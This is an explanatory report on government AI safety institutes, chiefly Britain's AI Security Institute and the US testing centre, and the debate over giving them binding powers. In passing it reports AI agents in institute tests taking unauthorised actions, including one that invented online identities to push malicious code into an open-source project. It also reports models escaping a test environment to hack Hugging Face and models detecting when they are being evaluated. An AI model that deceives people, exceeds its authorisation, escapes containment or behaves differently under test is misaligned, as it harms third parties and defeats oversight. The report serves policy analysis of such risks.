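# What AI safety institutes need in order to change how companies behave

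## What AI safety institutes are and the case that they need binding rules

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and helps develop standards for them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. Their names vary and keep changing. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

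Almost none of these bodies can compel a company to do anything. They test models when developers let them, then publish or pass on their findings. Critics conclude that such an institute risks becoming symbolic unless the law sets enforceable obligations for dangerous systems, companies have some reason to comply, and the people who build and use the systems learn what the rules require of them. A legal obligation is enforceable if an authority can establish a breach and penalize it. Defenders of this arrangement answer that an institute learns more, and keeps better access to models, when it is not a regulator.

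### What an institute does

AI safety institutes mostly run evaluations, which are structured attempts to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers may ask a model to find exploitable flaws in software, measure how far it would help a novice with dangerous biology, or try to talk it out of its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding document, named four priorities: abilities that would help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and signs that people could lose control of a system, for instance because it deceives its operators or copies itself. The department argued that government should do this testing because most evaluations of the leading models took place within the companies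 that made them, where no outsider could verify the results, and because tests that bear on national security require knowledge that only governments hold.

Institutes also do research, because the tests are still new. The department wanted work on the gap between what a model can do and what evaluators can get it to do, since a test that misses an ability can make a model seem safer than it is. Institutes also help write standards, which turn one laboratory's method into a procedure that others can repeat. Finally, they help share information. Competition law and worries about trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell one another, and in 2023 developers had no clear channel to the British government either, so the department offered the institute as a trusted intermediary.

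The British institute grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. Ministers renamed it in September and relaunched it as an institute around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit (NIST, 2023). The US Department of Commerce, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), placed the new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and does not regulate. According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj's *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), companies had until then only briefed officials on the risks of their models; at Bletchley, the participating companies committed to independent testing. Japan set up an institute in February 2024. That May in Seoul, ten countries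 and the European Union signed a statement of intent to form an international network.

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute by autumn 2024. They treated those of Britain, the United States and Japan as the original type: technical government bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The institutes' resources differ widely. The American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024, while the British AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office belongs to the network of institutes but also enforces a law, the EU AI Act.

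### Tester, standards writer, regulator, court

Much confusion about institutes comes from treating four different jobs as one. A tester finds out what a model does. A standards writer describes how to test models and what good practice is, and companies can ignore these standards unless a law or contract requires them to comply. A regulator has statutory powers, meaning powers given by legislation, to demand documents, order changes, stop a sale or seek a penalty. If a company disputes the regulator's action, a court decides whether the company broke the law and whether the regulator acted lawfully. Most institutes do the first job and some of the second.

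Events in June 2026 showed publicly that testing a model and acting on the results are separate jobs. The British institute tested Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, before its launch. A member of the House of Lords then told the chamber that the institute had found ways around the model's safeguards and that Anthropic had released it anyway. The minister's reply, in the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), neither confirmed nor denied this. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that three days after the launch the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company suspended access for all customers. The British institute had no authority to act on its findings, and the US officials who did act relied on export controls, which have nothing to do with testing institutes.

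### The argument in steps

The Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) called on governments to move "from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments". The reasoning behind that demand, as applied to institutes, is roughly as follows.

1. A test can reveal no more than the tester's access to the model allows.
2. An institute without legal powers has access only if the company consents.
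3. The institute's findings bind no one.
4. Competition rewards the company that releases early.
5. So an institute can test often and well, and still change nothing about what companies do.

The critics describe the problems with access in good detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which draws on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations, found that testers usually just sent prompts to a model through an online interface and could not examine its training data. Small later changes to a product can also override the underlying model's safety features, so the public may use a different version from the one an institute tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for private auditors, therefore asks for deep access to non-public information.

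In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the British institute the pre-release access it asked for. Companies have since become more willing to grant access, and by June 2026 the British institute was one of a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's two newest models before release. But access is still voluntary, and Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute cannot make a company engage with it and cannot respond if it finds a serious risk. The government's founding document for the institute disclaimed any responsibility for release decisions and any intention to certify a system as safe.

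The case for binding rules depends mostly on the claim about competition, because an institute's lack of power would hardly matter if companies had sufficient reasons of their own to hold a model back after a bad result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for internal checks that could resist commercial pressure and found few. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing concern that developers are raising their risk thresholds and releasing models without published evaluations as they race. It also cites 43 runs of a role-playing exercise in which racing made failures more likely, though this is weak evidence about how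 real company leaders behave. Together, these findings suggest that many companies have little internally that would stop the release of a model they knew to be dangerous, though they don't show that any company has released one.

The argument shows only that an institute *can* be active and useless, not that any institute is. It also assumes that companies consent without pressure. Araujo and colleagues think that institutes probably negotiated better access because they belong to governments, which can legislate if companies refuse. If so, the prospect of legislation influences companies, but only while they believe it could happen. A government that drops its plans to legislate gives up that leverage.

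### What "symbolic" would look like

An AI safety institute is symbolic if, over several years, it almost never changes what companies or other authorities do, however many models it tests or papers it publishes. Observers could check this by counting the releases that companies delayed or altered after a test, the safeguards they repaired, the facts they disclosed that they would otherwise have withheld, the times they faced consequences for refusing access, and the decisions by other authorities that relied on the institute's findings.

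Fixes that result from an institute's testing are hard to count. If a company quietly fixes a problem before launch, there is no public record of it, so a useful institute may look idle. A company may also credit the testers with a fix it had already planned.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores the text of 21 governance instruments on eight domains of risk, from 0 for silence to 3 for substantive provisions with enforcement. Of the 168 scores, 58% are 0, 30% reflect only a mention, 10% reflect substantive provisions without enforcement, and 2%, or about three, reflect substantive provisions with enforcement. These scores don't measure how the instruments affect companies, since a law with a large fine can go unused for years and a tester with no powers can still persuade an engineer to fix a flaw within a day.

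### The case for keeping the tester out of regulation

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper that drew on people from industry, academia and civil society, makes the fullest case for the other side. It recommends that Parliament establish the British institute by statute as an independent technical body, but not make it a regulator. It argues that companies cooperate with the institute because they respect its expertise, much as they respect NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and that the institute would lose that position if it had regulatory powers.

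There is evidence that companies give an institute access because they trust it. In the June 2026 debate, the minister said the institute got early access because developers respect it. Bollinger and colleagues dislike the dependence on goodwill, but still judge that no other independent body has matched the institute's operational access. But this evidence comes from one institute, with no comparison case. The institute also has unusually good staff and secret government knowledge that companies may want, and its government has at times promised legislation. Any of these might explain the access just as well as trust does.

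A related worry is that companies will be less candid with a tester who can punish them. A company that expects a penalty will have its lawyers read whatever it sends. The Ada Lovelace Institute offers medicine as a counterexample, where companies give regulators their clinical trial results because they cannot sell the drug otherwise. Both points seem right, but they apply to different kinds of information. Compulsion works well for information the regulator knows to ask for, while trust is better at bringing out what nobody thought to ask about, such as an engineer's remark that a model behaved oddly last week. Drug regulators have had decades to learn what to ask for, but regulators of advanced AI are only beginning.

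One solution is to separate the tester from the regulator. A Tony Blair Institute paper points to the National Data Guardian, a British official who issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner holds the enforcement powers. But the paper also proposes that the AI institute share relevant information with sector regulators so that they can hold developers to account. A company that knows the tester may pass its disclosures to the regulator has much the same reason to be careful with both. Separation therefore protects candour only if there are limits on what the tester shares, and those limits leave the regulator with less information.

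The science of evaluation is also immature, and the two camps largely agree about the facts. The British government conceded at the outset that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or show that safeguards work. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that developers can game the tests by training on them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that some models can now detect with high accuracy when they are undergoing a safety evaluation, which makes it harder to infer from the test how they behave elsewhere. *Position* (2026) argues that testing behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. A statute that fixed today's test protocols would therefore become outdated. The Tony Blair Institute proposes leaving thresholds, metrics and levels of access to expert bodies that can revise them. The immaturity of the science is a good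 argument against writing test methods into primary legislation, but a much weaker one against a plain duty to give testers access, because that duty does not depend on the science being finished.

Finally, an institute may have influence by informing people who hold power. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public over fears about hacking, the British institute published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government advised companies on their defences. None of this required power over Anthropic, but it did require readers with the means to act. Those means are limited, since a bank, for example, can patch its own systems but has no say over the release of a model.

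The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest, and much of it is about which body should hold binding powers and how soon those powers should exist. The Tony Blair Institute called making companies' voluntary commitments legally binding a step in the right direction, but left open which commitments could become workable legal duties. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the British institute itself to have blocking powers. Its newer proposal, as summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), is for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. Araujo and colleagues see merits in separating expertise from regulatory power, but allow that a single agency with both might write technically sounder rules.

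### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without corruption. An institute that depends on a company for access to its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of that company. Institutes also hire from a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for the developers and are valuable because of what they learned there. The British institute's own account of its leadership lists former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

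Defenders see the close relationship between institutes and companies as trust, while critics see it as capture, and an outsider often cannot tell which it is. Araujo and colleagues also report a concern that a friendly voluntary arrangement may weaken support for regulation by giving the impression that the problem is already being handled. They suggest transparency as a safeguard, along with keeping regulation in other agencies. Statutory powers alone would not prevent capture, since industries have captured plenty of regulators. But a right of access would remove one source of pressure on institutes, the fear that a harsh report will end their supply of models.

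### High-risk systems and frontier models

Calls for safety institutes often come with calls for "enforceable obligations on high-risk systems", which is misleading because high-risk systems and frontier models are different categories. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws need something easier to measure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says American bills commonly use the amount of training computation, along with cost or revenue, while the EU sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models directly. A high-risk system, under the EU AI Act, is an AI system used where errors can seriously harm people, such as in hiring, credit or medical devices. A crude program that sorts job applications may therefore be high-risk but far from the frontier,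 while a frontier model still inside its developer's laboratory is not yet being used for such purposes.

The step-by-step argument fits frontier models well. Only a handful of companies make them, much of the feared harm comes from what the models can do regardless of who uses them, and the period before release is a natural time to test them. If one of those companies refuses access, the institute has no substitute.

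For high-risk systems, nearly every step changes. There are too many providers for any institute to test all their products. Buyers already have the system, so a sector regulator may be able to examine it without the developer's permission. Most importantly, the harm depends on the setting in which the system is used. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that an evaluation of GPT-4 reveals very little about the safety of an app that uses it. The Tony Blair Institute, which is on the other side of the debate, agrees that safety is not a property of the model alone. It therefore matters most whether the regulators of medicine, finance and employment have the money, staff and rules they need. The Tony Blair Institute noted that the British government had allocated £10 million to start building those regulators' capabilities, compared with £400 million for the AI safety institute up to the end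 of the decade.

Even binding rules on AI can leave companies unsure how to comply. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* finds that the Act does not settle what a provider should do if the most accurate and robust design is one that people cannot effectively oversee. The Act leaves such questions to technical standards that do not yet exist. An institute could help write those standards, which may be the most useful thing it does for high-risk systems.

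### Five questions for any institute

AI safety institutes are set up so differently across countries that a general verdict on them would be of little use. The following questions apply to each case.

1. **Can the institute get access?** It matters whether access is a right or a favour, whether it comes early enough to affect a release, and whether it covers the version the public will use.
2. **Must companies tell it things?** Testers can examine only what they know exists. A duty to report incidents, internal test results or models in development may reveal more than another round of prompts.
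3. **Does anything follow from a bad result?** The consequence might be a delay, a repair, a fine or a public warning, and another authority may impose it, provided that authority receives the findings and has the power to use them.
4. **Is it independent and funded?** Independence from companies is half of this. The other half is independence from ministers: the American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
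5. **Do firms gain by complying?** The Tony Blair Institute wanted incentives to accompany any binding rule. A firm that loses customers to a less careful rival, and risks nothing by copying it, has a reason to do the minimum even where the law is clear.

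## Britain: expert testing without a right of access

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence for voluntary testing. It is among the largest and best-funded AI safety institutes, the leading developers have usually let it examine their models before release, and its staff have found flaws that the developers then tried to fix. But it has no legal right to see any model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American companies to keep their new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and Britain had no law it could use to require access.

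### Staff, money and models

The Star reports that the institute draws its 100 or so staff from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

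The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million per financial year. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, put it at £80 million a year in a speech in December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Neither source explains the difference. The lower figure may be older, or the higher one may include grants to outside researchers. The institute lists more than £15 million of these, which would bring the total to about £81 million. That second explanation is a guess, because the institute doesn't state whether the grants are annual or whether the £66 million already covers them. For the institute's own yearly funding, £66 million is the safer figure. The Star also mentions £360 million of government backing, which must be a total over several years, since it equals about five and a half years of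 funding at £66 million.

Metreweli compared her £80 million with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year, which is 25,000 times as much. The comparison is hard to interpret because the larger number covers a whole industry, and a tester doesn't need to spend in proportion to what it tests. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which its annual budget may not reflect.

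By October 2025 the institute had tested over 30 models, some before release and some after, according to an answer in Hansard by the minister Kanishka Narayan, who described all of this work as voluntary collaboration with the developers. In July 2026 he told Parliament that the institute was getting pre-deployment access to recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, as reported in eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That list leaves out Meta and every Chinese developer. The government's stated ambition is wider. In *AI Security Institute*, the ministerial statement that gave the body its present name, Kyle (2025) promised to test models wherever they came from, open or closed. The institute needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, once it has been released,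 but by then the release can't be reversed.

How much the institute knows about companies' internal work is less clear. It advertises privileged access to developers' "development approaches", but The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. These descriptions could both be accurate if companies explain their safety methods but don't share their training data and techniques. In that case, when the institute finds that a safeguard fails, it often cannot tell why.

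Cooperation gives the institute some things that a legal right alone might not. Over four days in July 2026 it ran 122 cyber tests on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests. It probably could not have done that without the developers' help. In 10 of the runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. The test conditions were unusual, so the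 numbers don't describe ordinary customer use, but they do show that a government tester can itself create risk. That is a reason for any future law to put duties on the tester as well as on the developers.

The institute's strongest claim to influence is that companies repair flaws its tests find. The Star reports that the institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, and that they needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They pass such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and notes that evaluators in other countries, including the United States, now use Inspect, its free testing software. This work is more than symbolic,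 but most of the evidence for it comes from the institute's own staff and the government. The evidence also concerns flaws that a developer was willing to repair, so we can infer little from it about what happens when a repair would delay a profitable launch.

The institute also has little independence from ministers. Jade Leung is both its chief technology officer and an adviser to the prime minister. In February 2025 a minister, Peter Kyle, changed the institute's name, and arguably its remit, with a written statement. He said the new name better described what the team had always done, and that its work does not focus on bias or discrimination. But the institute's 2023 founding document listed bias among the effects on society it was to study.

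### The Mythos test

The institute's best-known success is its test of Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 over fears about hacking. Anthropic chose to let the institute test it. According to The Star, no other government body outside the United States had access for safety testing.

The institute's findings came out six days after the announcement. Outsiders could not easily check Anthropic's claim that its model was too dangerous to sell, because they could not use the model, and the claim also advertised how powerful the model was. A test by a government body with no stake in the sale was therefore very useful to anyone deciding how seriously to take the warning. One of the institute's tests that spring was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The institute found that models from Anthropic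 and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster. A company's security team can do more with that kind of result than with a general statement that AI is getting better at hacking.

The findings probably had readers whom outsiders cannot identify, in addition to the security experts who cited them. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

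The case shows the value of speed and expertise, but it was an easy test of the voluntary system. Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back, so the institute's results could only support that decision, and the case didn't test what would happen if the company and the institute disagreed. The dispute two months later over whether Anthropic had released Fable 5 despite the institute's findings came closer to testing this.

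### The White House request of September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official defended it to Politico by saying that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

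The official's defence more or less confirms that the request was made. How the companies responded is less certain. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI replied when Kelly's publication, ITPro, asked for confirmation. The reporting connects the request with the three models launched that week, and later accounts treat the institute's access as having stopped. But no statement from either company establishes that it withheld a particular model because Washington asked. Kelly also counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing, so American pressure may not be the whole explanation.

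The official's phrase about existing policy is also puzzling, because Anthropic had let the institute test its two newest models before release as recently as June. Possibly US agencies had always tested first and had finished early enough for the British to test too. If so, a rule about the order of testing can block British testing before release without anyone deciding to ban it, because a US review that lasts until launch day leaves no time for it.

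The Trump administration then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access without running afoul of the administration, according to Reuters (Rozen, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but the models had launched before the Politico report appeared, so the real interruption may have been longer.

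Testing has since resumed, and the institute later found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). But the reversal did not make Britain's access more secure, because the US government dropped its objection to sharing without requiring anyone to share. The institute now visibly depends on the consent of both the developer and the US government, and either can withdraw it without notice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, conclude that it can no longer take privileged access for granted.

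The episode also suggests that the theory about trust is wrong if it means that trust is enough to maintain access. The institute had done nothing to lose the companies' trust in September, it had no regulatory powers for them to fear, and its technical reputation was as good as ever. Access still stopped, for reasons to do with relations between two governments.

### The law that did not arrive

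Ministers had once planned to give this a legal basis. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had not introduced such a bill by October 2026. The government had gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

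The question came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The government responded with plans for a team to deal with incidents involving AI agents. In August, eWEEK reported that Narayan had defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation. He had taken the same position before MPs on 8 July, when he accepted that a law could eventually be part of the government's approach.

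On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what duties they had to report such incidents. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also called it a clear conflict of interest that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA. ARIA is a public agency that funds advanced research, some of it on AI. It is separate from the institute, but both draw on the same small group of people.

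Later that month the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, on 23 September and committed only to "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Politico published its story about the White House the next day.

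Each year without a bill makes the threat of legislation less believable, so companies have less reason to agree when the institute asks for access. A government can still reasonably take time over a law on a technology that changes this fast.

### Two proposals for binding powers

In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release, and intervene when someone identifies a harm. According to MLex's summary, the group called the AI Security Institute's technical capacity world-class but found it "disconnected from regulatory action", which leaves a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it.

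A right of access alone would close only half of that gap. If the institute could demand any model and found one that gave detailed help with a biological weapon, it could now tell the developer, ministers and perhaps the public. None of them would have a power designed for the situation, and the developer could release the model anyway. The proposed regulator would have both the findings and the power to act on them. Giving those powers to a new body would also keep the tester separate from the regulator, though that protects candour only if there are limits on what the two share.

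*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, made the most detailed parliamentary case. The committee has eleven Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. It opened its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from the institute and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

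The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework and called for action on all of them. Three concern powers the institute lacks.

The committee lists the lack of statutory powers over access to models as a separate gap. It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release. To require access, Parliament would have to define "a model". eWEEK points out that a duty could cover the base model alone or the agent that customers will use, with its tools, passwords and network connections. The July tests suggest that the difference is large, because the worst behaviour occurred when models could act on the open internet.

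Testing a model can't verify everything its developer claims about safety. A company may say that it monitors how its staff use an unreleased system, or that it could shut down a runaway agent within minutes. Nobody can confirm either claim by sending prompts to the model; an independent evaluator would need documents, interviews and perhaps a visit. The committee treats the lack of independent verification separately from the lack of access, and it also objects that developers need not produce evidence of safety before release. At present the institute has to find the flaws, often in a few days. A duty to produce evidence would shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to make the case that their safeguards work.

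**Power to stop a release.** The committee observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ", and it lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as a further gap. It holds that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. That is sensible, because a testing body can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but how much of that danger a country should accept in return for the model's benefits is a political question. The first gap on the committee's list is that Britain has no definition of unacceptable harm or agreed risk thresholds. Without them, an official with the power to stop releases would have no settled basis for using it, and companies could not predict when it might be used.

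The remaining gaps include controls on how companies use models internally before release, mandatory incident reports, safeguards for irreversible releases, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee doesn't think any one law would suffice. It describes five approaches that may have to work together: targeted regulation of known risks, a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also wants to protect the cooperation and supply of talent that have made the institute's work possible, so it evidently believes that binding powers and voluntary cooperation can coexist.

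### Could a British law cost Britain access?

The government responded on 6 December 2026, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, appeared on the BBC's Sunday political programme. Reynolds said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin quotes him warning that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, a Press Association report (Corbett, 2026), quotes him as saying that the matter is "not as easy" as passing a law. The Guardian reported a related fear among officials that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator.

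Reynolds spoke the day after Metreweli called for independent testing before release to become an established part of AI development, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine. The two positions are compatible, since one can want a practice to become normal without wanting Britain alone to mandate it. Still, aviation and medicine are odd models for a voluntary norm, because the law requires manufacturers in both industries to submit to safety assessment.

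Reynolds's objection contains at least three claims, and they deserve separate treatment.

The broadest objection is that Britain cannot slow the technology down by itself, because the race is largely between American and Chinese companies. This is true, and the Commons committee concedes that the majority of the most advanced models come from firms headquartered in those two countries, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.) But it is a weak objection to the current proposals. A duty to let the institute test a model is meant to inform Britain about the risks it faces and give it some say over what is sold there, and it could do both without slowing companies in California.

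A second claim is that developers would withhold their products from Britain. Byrne replies, as Constantin reports it, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Foreign carmakers have to meet British safety rules to sell cars there. The EU already regulates foreign AI developers in this way and can fine them, but its market is far larger. A developer might well decide that Britain is not worth the trouble, or launch there a few months late. It might also fear that if Britain can demand a test before release, dozens of other countries could do the same, each with its own procedure.

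How likely a developer is to leave must depend on what the law requires. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving the institute early access to their main models in July 2026. A law requiring them to continue, with a firm deadline for the institute to finish, would add little to their costs, and it would be strange for them to leave a rich country over it. A power to block a launch could be expensive for a company and give its rivals an advantage. The objection that developers would leave is therefore much stronger against a power to stop releases than against a right of access, but Reynolds's argument doesn't distinguish between the two.

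The officials' fear for the institute's early access is the last and most serious of the three, because a British sales law would not cover some models. Anthropic did not put Mythos on general sale, so a duty that applied only to products entering the British market might never have applied to it. Such a duty might also miss systems that companies use only inside their own laboratories. Britain would still depend on goodwill for access to those models, and a company annoyed by regulation could withdraw that access without breaking the law.

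But Britain lost early access in September without having passed any law. The June dispute over Fable 5 had already shown that Washington could use its export controls to cut off foreign users. In both cases the threat to British access came from the US government, and Britain's lack of regulation did not prevent it. These episodes cannot show that regulation would be harmless, since Britain has not tried it.

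If a statutory duty had been in place in September, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had a legal obligation to weigh against the White House's request, which apparently had no legal force. They might have cited that obligation as a reason to share. Or they might have delayed their British launches until the US review was over, leaving British customers waiting for the new models and making Reynolds's prediction partly true. A duty would have made it riskier for the companies to exclude the institute quietly, but it could not have ensured that both the testers and the customers got the models on time.

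The government has some leverage without new powers over developers, chiefly as a buyer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help set requirements for the British firms that evaluate AI used in critical national infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. Public bodies could then buy AI systems that a certified evaluator had examined. This would require widening the institute's mandate, and it wouldn't address dangerous models that the state doesn't want to buy. But a supplier who refused to cooperate would lose a contract, a larger penalty than suppliers now face for refusing the institute.

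### The G20 plan

The government is pursuing an international agreement instead of a domestic law. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and intends to use it to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Business Quarter reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the compact to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Burnham has also kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the negotiations end. The plan was taking shape by the time the White House reversed its request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. The Commons committee is gathering evidence for a more ambitious goal, a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027.

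The G20 is a logical place to seek a compact because the United States and China are both members. A common rule would remove the fear that developers will punish whichever country acts first, and it would spare developers a different test in each country. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot pass binding law. Both China and the government that asked companies to withhold models from Britain in September would have to agree.

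Even if the members of a compact agreed that independent evaluators should test frontier models before release, each would still need a way to hold companies to it. Britain would have to rely on its current voluntary arrangement or pass the kind of statute that Reynolds rejected. Preparing the statute now would let Britain act as soon as a compact was signed, and would make Burnham's reserved option more believable to the companies in the meantime. A business secretary who says publicly that such a law would backfire makes that option less believable.

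## The US testing centre: voluntary agreements and a dispute over independence

The American testing centre answers to the government with jurisdiction over most of the leading developers. It has agreements with five of them, but it cannot require anyone to hand over a model. Its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, and it has lost two directors since April 2026. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what the leading models can do, and since the autumn its officials have been reporting to the White House. Critics fear that its findings will now be skewed to favour the administration and the industry. Others think that reporting to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money.

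### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed within NIST, according to the agency's slides (NIST, 2025). Lutnick had described the idea at an awards ceremony in late May, saying that people wanted somewhere to go to find out whether a model was safe and that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The centre has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since autumn 2026. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces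 ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

The centre's work has changed less than its names. It kept testing models after Trump took office, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, helping with voluntary standards, and running unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also studies foreign systems for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour.

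The centre is also supposed to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". This fits badly with its other tasks, because its tests could supply the best evidence for regulating a company whose regulation it has to argue against overseas.

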